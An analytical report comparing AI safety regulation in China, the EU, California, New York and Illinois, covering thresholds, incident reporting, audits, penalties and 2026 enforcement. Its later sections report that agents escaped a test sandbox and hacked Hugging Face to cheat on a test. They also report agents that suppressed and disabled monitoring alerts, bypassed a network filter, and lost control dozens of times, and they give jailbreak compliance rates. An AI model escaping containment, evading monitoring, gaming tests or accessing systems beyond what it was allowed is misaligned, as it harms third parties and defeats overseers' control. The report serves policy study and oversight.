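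Anthropic faced a similar doubt in May 2025, when it was about to launch Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Although no law required it to, Anthropic launched the model with a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, as a precaution. It improved the security of the model's weights and made the model harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its safeguards.

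In cyber evaluations, testers can let the model work alone. They might build a copy of a company's network with known weaknesses, tell the model to reach a protected file and count how often it succeeds. Even a low success rate can be serious because an attacker can keep trying. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

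1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds in 6 percent of its attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, so it could still be a capable attacker. A service with 6 percent bad answers would pass China's content test.

Government-linked testers also study how much a model helps amateurs. In November 2025, the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published a test of fifteen Chinese code-writing models and rated two high risk. Zhang and colleagues report that one concern was how often non-professionals managed to generate complete attack code. In the West, cyber ability has already affected the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

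Under the European code, companies should also run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, which may depend on training compute, the stage of development or how many users have access. The American states leave the schedule to each company's framework.

### What a company owes when a model reaches a threshold

At a lower threshold, a company might filter questions and answers more strictly or limit who can use the API. At a higher one, it might delay the release. The three state laws require the company to describe its safeguards and then carry them out, but they don't prescribe any of these steps.

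Europe goes further on paper, since Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to reduce systemic risks and secure the model adequately. But "adequately" is imprecise, and the provider is still the first to judge which safeguards are enough.

### What the public sees and what only officials see

Under the American state laws, a large developer's transparency report on a new model must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The company can put this information in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the kind of material it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

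Assessments of internal use are confidential. A late amendment to SB 53 took them out of the public reports, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A large developer normally sends a summary of them to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. It can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the office, whereas in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree to a different schedule.

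This secrecy is defensible, since a detailed account of an unreleased model could attract thieves. But the public may learn very little about a company's most capable model while the company's staff are already using it.

Under the European code, developers disclose more to officials and less to the public. Signatories give the AI Office their framework and a safety report on each model, and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The table compares the main duties for a large developer. New York's duties begin in January 2027.

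| Duty | EU, under the Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | To the AI Office | Public | Public and "in detail" | Public, from 2028 |
| Thresholds | Set by the developer, within the Code's rules | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Set by the developer |
| Safety report on a new model | To the AI Office | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary, machine-readable |
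| Internal-use assessments | No separate quarterly summary | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Outside check | Usually independent evaluators | Developer describes its use of third parties | Developer describes its use of third parties | Annual audit, from 2028 |
| Usual incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

New York and Illinois also prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and contains no test results.

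### Reporting incidents

The state laws require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: a catastrophe as the law defines it, a death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and a death or injury after a loss of control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

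California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so waiting for an internal investigation to reach a firm conclusion doesn't delay the deadline. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

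The European reporting deadlines depend on the harm. According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to send one.

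California's narrower list of reportable incidents matters more than its longer reporting deadline. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights from a company's servers and nobody was hurt, the European code would give the company five days to report the breach. The state laws would probably not require a report until the theft resulted in death or bodily injury, when a warning could be too late.

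Officials keep individual incident reports out of public records, but each state will publish anonymous, combined information once a year, beginning with California in January 2027.

### Illinois's independent auditors

California and New York both considered compulsory audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement from both bills. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The original bill for New York's RAISE Act also required audits.

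Illinois kept the audit requirement, and from 1 January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delayed start gives developers time to fit the audit into the compliance programmes they build for the other two states. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

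The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider to see all the evidence.

The audit should make it harder for a company to claim it ran tests that it didn't. It is less useful for catching a poor plan, because the auditor checks compliance with the law and the law lets the company choose its thresholds.

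### Weak promises, faithfully kept

Suppose a company sets its biological threshold at the ability to design an entirely new pathogen without human help. Its model can't do that, but it can guide a graduate student through making a known one. The company tests the model, truthfully reports that it is below the threshold, and adds no safeguards.

Critics of self-set thresholds worry that this would be legal. In California, the attorney general could argue that the framework is inadequate, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with existing biological weapons. But SB 53 only requires the company to describe how it approaches its thresholds, and no official has to approve them, so the attorney general would be far from certain to win.

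Companies can also weaken their promises over time. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped a commitment to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. METR's policy director worried that giving up "binary thresholds" could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step causes alarm.

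SB 53 was already in force by then, so the episode is a good test of what it can do. Breaking a promise to pause carries a penalty of up to $1 million if the promise is in the framework that the law requires. But a company can legally remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could also keep its boldest promises in a separate voluntary policy and put ones that are easier to keep in its legal framework. Breaking the voluntary promises might carry no penalty unless the company had misled the public about them.

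Defenders of these laws reply that published promises are much better than private ones. Before 2026, a company that quietly ignored its own policy risked little more than its reputation. Now California's attorney general can sue a large developer that departs from its framework or makes misleading statements about it. California also protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks from retaliation when they report violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. Legislators removed contractors from this protection late in the bill's passage.

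Publishing these policies also lets outsiders compare companies. If one developer adds safeguards after a 20-point uplift and another waits for 50, journalists, customers and lawmakers can ask the second one why. METR's policy director was able to criticise Anthropic's change because both versions of its policy were public.

This reply is convincing about dishonesty but much less so about competition. Once the attorney general can enforce every firm commitment in a framework, a company's lawyers have a reason to write fewer of them. And if Anthropic was right that pausing alone would put it at too great a disadvantage, a law that lets each rival set its own thresholds doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues see the revision as a reason to put such frameworks into binding law. Binding law would help only if it also set minimum thresholds or let a regulator reject weak ones.

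Europe comes closer to this than the states do. The AI Act itself requires providers to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission can argue that a provider's chosen tier is too lax even if the provider has followed its framework perfectly. How much this matters will depend on whether officials have the expertise and the nerve to overrule a developer's scientists.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

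As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force of the three. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do Illinois's disclosure statement and whistleblower rules. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers will operate in those states anyway. OpenAI has endorsed this approach, calling it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

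Congress could still displace the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. SB 53 expressly gives way where federal law preempts it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration then tried other routes:

- In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
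- In March 2026, the White House published a framework that called on Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability without creating a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).
- In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that state laws give way where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

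None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. Zhang and colleagues think that generally only an act of Congress can preempt state laws of this kind. The executive order can still pressure states through lawsuits and funding. Colorado replaced its broader AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it from xAI and the Justice Department.

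The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June discussion draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced on 23 July covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on these developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the three state laws. If "new" means adopted after the federal act, the existing laws might stay in force, but other states couldn't pass similar ones.

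Utah could be one of those states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator there, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. He told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for a single national approach because companies struggle with conflicting state rules. His argument is reasonable for AI law in general, since his group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but it is weaker for frontier developers, who face three laws with nearly the same text.

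Politics has since moved in the states' favour. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte hopes to get this summer's bill through the House before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to the Russian business newspaper *Vedomosti* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline for a bill that would make the federal law a minimum standard, overriding only state laws that protect people less. President Trump could veto such a bill, which is far from what he requested in his March framework.

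With a federal floor, Congress would also have to decide whether to compare state laws to it as a whole or duty by duty, because the states are strict about different duties. For example, if the federal act required annual audits and gave developers five days to report incidents, New York's law would be stricter on reporting, with its 72-hour deadline, but weaker on audits, which it doesn't require.

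## Who can stop a model, and what has been enforced

A law can make developers publish plans and report incidents without giving anyone the power to stop a model. Regulators might want that power during training and internal use, before launch, or after launch. The CAC is strongest before launch, and the European Commission is strongest after it. No regulator has clear power over training and internal use, although the most notorious AI incident of 2026 happened during testing.

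### Legal powers and maximum penalties

The CAC can keep a public chatbot offline by not accepting its filing. After launch, it relies on Article 21 of the Interim Measures, which refers officials to the penalties in other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information. If those laws don't provide a penalty, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

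The Interim Measures set no fine of their own. Under the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, officials can fine a company up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if its failure to stop banned content has especially serious consequences. They can also close its website or app, which would probably cost a popular chatbot company far more.

In Europe, a developer doesn't need approval to launch a general-purpose model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. These powers come from Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act. Under Article 93, the Commission can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's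 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to supply information or access to a model.

SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for them. The penalties apply to large frontier developers that fail to publish or report what the law requires, make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or break their own frameworks. From January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also relies on civil penalties. To stop a model, California would have to persuade a judge, probably under a law that is not specifically about AI.

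| Moment | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | CAC can withhold acceptance of the filing | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| After launch | Correction, suspension or closure; fines under other laws | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53; court orders under general law |
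| Training and internal use | No power under the Interim Measures | Disputed | Penalties for breaking a framework; court orders under general law |

A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe and up to $1 million per violation in California.

### China's record

China's largest known use of its power over launches was the months-long delay of chatbots in 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect that August. Companies then released several major products, CNA reports.

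It is much harder to find out how often the CAC has stopped a particular model since then, because the agency publishes only successful filings. Bit Wise suggests that the filing requirement could lead companies to sell to businesses instead of the public, or to launch abroad while they wait.

Enforcement after launch is easier to see, as in the CAC's April 2026 campaign against unfiled products. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes enforcement as intensifying during the year, driven by labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules. The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require services to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that people can recognise them.

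These actions show that Chinese officials are willing to act against AI companies. But none of them targeted a dangerous capability, so they don't show whether officials would recognise a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### Europe's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two groups of requests. One group covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI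 Office.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

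The Commission is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found what they provided insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission also convened its panel of independent scientists on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. As of early December, it appears not to have fined any model provider or restricted any model under the AI Act.

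The companies may have a good defence, because the incidents happened during testing and the AI Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the law, argue that the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The members' reading seems closer to the text if a company never releases the model. The Commission has a better argument if the company later sells it in Europe, because the company is required to have dealt with systemic risks by then.

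Europe also has practical problems. The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. Pisonero Hernández reported an earlier count of 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU took months to get Anthropic's Mythos for testing after the American export-control orders in June. Europe's power to demand access is of limited use if Washington forbids the company to grant it.

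The EU has a larger maximum fine for services with a large audience. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act because it had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties and could face fines of up to 6 percent of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). This user threshold is closer to China's concern with a service's audience than to the AI Act's compute threshold.

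### California sues under older laws

California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but state officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attack would have been reportable if it had caused death or injury, and there is no sign that it did. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said it had been a mistake to settle for the narrower SB 53.

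In a second possible case, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said it had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If OpenAI made that commitment in the framework that SB 53 requires, the law penalises breaking it. The state appears not to have sought a penalty under SB 53 for this so far.

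The attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The title of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both of which long predate modern AI.

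California alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

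The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The state could reach a much higher figure by counting violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements. But it also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to surrender profits, and either order would matter far more to the company.

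One incident in the lawsuit may fall under SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Incident reports under the law are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

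Four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for a court order rather than damages. Private plaintiffs face a further obstacle under this law, because they must show that they lost money or property themselves.

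In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the most forceful American action that year. Like Bonta, federal officials used an existing power. This let them act quickly, but no legislature had decided when such a power should apply to an AI model.

### Halts that developers chose

Several companies paused some of their work in 2026 without a regulator ordering them to. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

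On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

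No American or European law explicitly required a pause, and the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks may not apply to an unreleased model. The closest legal duty was probably SB 53's requirement that a company follow its published framework. If OpenAI's framework promised certain safeguards during development and the company didn't have them, continuing could have cost it up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model, so fear of another attack, lawsuits or lost customers seems a likelier motive for pausing.

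These pauses covered training and internal use, where regulators have the least power. But each company decided what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and no outsider had to agree. A company with less money or a more impatient board might have chosen differently.

### The White House accord and other proposals

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). KPBS notes that the agreement is nonbinding, so a company that broke it would face no penalty under the accord itself. But California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company's safety assurances were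 misleading, and a state could use a broken promise under the accord in the same way.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. He also calls for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who could watch a model during training might notice an escape days before the victim did. They still couldn't stop the run unless a contract or law gave them that power, and a company could end a voluntary arrangement when it became inconvenient. China has not proposed anything similar, according to CNA.

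OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the proposal mentions conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and expose confidential information. The amendment would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt, but the company would still decide whether to stop the model.

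Another proposal is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) examines how developers could make one. A developer might argue that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, or that it could but the controls around it would prevent one. If a regulator had to accept the argument before training or release could continue, the developer would bear the burden of proof. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state has to show that the company broke the law.

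### Veto or disclosure

The case for a veto is that if a model could cause irreversible harm, a penalty afterwards is a poor substitute for stopping the model beforehand. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, and the case could take years. If the agents had shut down a hospital network and patients had died, no court order could have undone that harm.

But a veto over launches would not have prevented that attack either, because OpenAI had not launched the models. To prevent such incidents, a regulator would need a say over testing and internal use, which is more intrusive than anything in the Interim Measures. It would also need staff who could judge whether a test environment was secure.

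Disclosure lets people outside the government check what companies do. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's publications with its commitments because the commitments were public. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, defends SB 53 on similar grounds. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management, lets officials verify their claims and produces evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* also calls for California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The lawsuit suggests this is needed, since the figure of more than 80 losses of control became public only after the attorney general investigated.

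The CAC's veto is much harder to check. If the regulator makes a company change its chatbot, the public can't tell whether officials found a security flaw or disliked an accurate answer about a politician. The company has little reason to complain, since it will need the same regulator's approval for later products.

A regulator could hold a veto without this secrecy. The EU's rules for cases that could end in a fine let a company see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A licensing body could follow similar rules, publish its reasons and meet fixed deadlines. American courts would probably require some of this.

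A veto also causes more delay when it covers many products. If each of the 1,245 services filed in China by October 2026 had waited two months, the average that Beijing officials reported, the companies would have waited a combined total of more than 200 years. Two-month reviews of ten frontier models a year would add up to 20 months. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was considering a full review only for high-risk models.

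A veto therefore makes more sense for a few very capable models than for a thousand ordinary chatbots, which is nearly the opposite of what China and the American states have chosen.

A government could abuse even a narrow veto. It might delay a company's next model because the current one criticised the president, and claim the delay was for security. Requiring the government to publish its reasons and letting the company appeal quickly to a court would make this harder. These safeguards would not help much if the company chose to quietly change the chatbot's answers to keep its launch date.

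## What each system can detect or prevent

A regulator can stop a model only if someone notices a problem. Chinese content rules are good at detecting political rumours, while Western frontier laws are better at detecting when models help with weapons. Both are poor at detecting problems inside a laboratory. In the cases below, California represents all three American states because New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions.

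### A political rumour or a call to protest

A chatbot might tell users that officials are hiding the death toll of a factory fire, and also suggest a time and place to gather. If the chatbot is open to the public in mainland China, the Interim Measures clearly apply.

The test before launch would show whether the chatbot tends to give this kind of answer, but it can't include a question about a fire that hasn't happened yet. Even the weekly keyword updates may be too slow for a rumour that spreads in an afternoon. The provider is more likely to catch the answer after launch. GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), requires the provider's monitoring staff to follow national policy and analyse third-party complaints. They could add a filter the same day, and the CAC could suspend the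 service if they didn't.

These controls may be weaker in languages other than Chinese. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

The Chinese system would also catch the story if it were true. If officials were hiding the death toll, the provider would face the same pressure to remove the answer, and the public would lose a warning.

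California's SB 53 doesn't apply to the rumour, so it requires no test or report. In Europe, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice must consider harmful manipulation, but one false story would hardly count as a systemic risk. The Digital Services Act is more relevant because it requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks to civic discourse. A call to a peaceful protest is generally lawful speech in Europe and the United States, so officials there would have no reason to look for it.

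### Help with a biological weapon

The Interim Measures also apply if a user persuades a public chatbot to guide them through making a dangerous pathogen. But the pre-launch test could easily miss the problem, since none of the 31 listed risks mentions weapons.

The standard requires a chatbot to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, but someone seeking a pathogen has good reason to disguise the request. Providers must also monitor what users type for malicious inputs, which should include attempts to jailbreak the model. However, the standard suggests assessing this by reviewing the provider's documents and logs, and it sets no pass mark for resisting such attacks.

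#### What CAISI found

The best public evidence on how Chinese models respond to malicious requests is an evaluation that CAISI published in September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to test three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

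The 94 percent figure is for malicious requests in general, and NIST's summary doesn't give one for biology. A model can also comply and still give useless instructions, so the figure doesn't show how often DeepSeek's model would have given serious help with a biological weapon. It doesn't show how DeepSeek's own app would respond with its filters on, either. CAISI isn't a disinterested judge, since the announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates".

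These are good reasons not to read the 94 percent as a measure of biological risk, but they don't account for such a large gap. DeepSeek runs a public chatbot in China, where such services must file with the content regulator. This suggests that a company can satisfy that regulator with a model that is easy to misuse in other ways. CAISI published the result a month before GB/T 45654-2025 took effect, so later models may do better. However, the new standard doesn't require a jailbreak test.

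CAISI tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers capability and cost on nine benchmarks but gives no figure for malicious requests, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards have improved. The results do suggest considerable scientific ability. V4 Pro scored 74 percent on FrontierScience, a set of hard problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 72 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Making a weapon is much harder than answering science questions, but if V4 Pro is as easy to jailbreak as R1-0528 was, the consequences could be worse.

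Neither set of published findings includes an uplift study. Outside testing of Chinese models has generally been limited. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results languished inside the government. He also notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from the UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023.

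#### What Western law would add

Frontier laws are best suited to this kind of harm, because a serious uplift study would probably reveal the danger before launch.

But a Californian could get the same help from a Chinese model that SB 53 doesn't cover, since none released by late October 2026 appears to have crossed the law's compute threshold. Even a developer the law covers would probably not have to report the case if police arrested the user before anyone was hurt, because in AGORA's copy of the text, a catastrophic risk becomes a reportable incident only when it causes harm.

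### Why a pass rate suits mild harms

The main Chinese test requires at least 90 percent of sampled answers to be acceptable. A chatbot that gives one bad answer in 1,000 would pass easily. If it fails at the same rate in daily use and gives 10 million answers a day, 10,000 of them would be bad. The true number would probably be lower because test questions are riskier than ordinary ones, but even one failure in 100,000 would mean 100 bad answers a day.

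How much this matters depends on the harm. For something like a rude stereotype, the total is roughly

expected harm = N × p × h,

where N is the number of answers, p is the share that are bad, and h is the harm that one bad answer does. Reducing p from 10 percent to 0.1 percent removes 99 percent of the harm. A sample of 1,000 questions can tell a regulator whether the company has achieved most of that reduction, and nobody needs p to be zero.

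With a biological weapon, h is so large that the total can be unacceptable even when p is tiny. Suppose a regulator would tolerate at most one working set of instructions a year. At 10 million answers a day, p would have to be below about 1 in 3.65 billion. No practical sample could confirm this. If a tester asks n independent questions and sees no failures, the test shows with 95 percent confidence only that

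p < 3 / n, approximately.

A system that answers 1,000 test questions perfectly could still fail 0.3 percent of the time, which would mean 30,000 bad answers a day. To confirm that it meets the regulator's limit, the tester would need about 11 billion questions without a failure.

Asking more questions also wouldn't solve the problem of users who try to make the model fail. The formula assumes failures are random, but someone who wants a pathogen will rephrase the request until something works, and may then share the wording with others. The average failure rate is a poor measure of how hard that wording is to find.

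The Chinese test is only one of several safeguards. Providers also monitor users, and non-binding emergency guidelines from September 2025 recommend automatic monitoring of questions and answers in real time, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Monitoring can limit most harms, because a provider that sees a bad answer can stop later ones. It offers less protection when the first bad answer already contains everything the user needs to cause harm.

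### An agent that escapes during testing

An AI system can go beyond its authorised task before it is launched, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers, largely to find a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

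OpenAI had a chance to notice much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the company resumed testing. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face around 10 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been hacked. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the alert to the hack the next day, and it disclosed its role on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first sign.

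California's lawsuit instead alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, carried out an outside investigation at OpenAI's request. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so the investigation can't settle what OpenAI knew in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

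#### Which duties applied

SB 53's duties on internal use applied before anything went wrong, but the summaries that developers send the state are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the agents.

State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack itself. The law exempts evaluations only in its clause on models that deceive their developers, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, which isn't the same as deceiving OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exception when it claims that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

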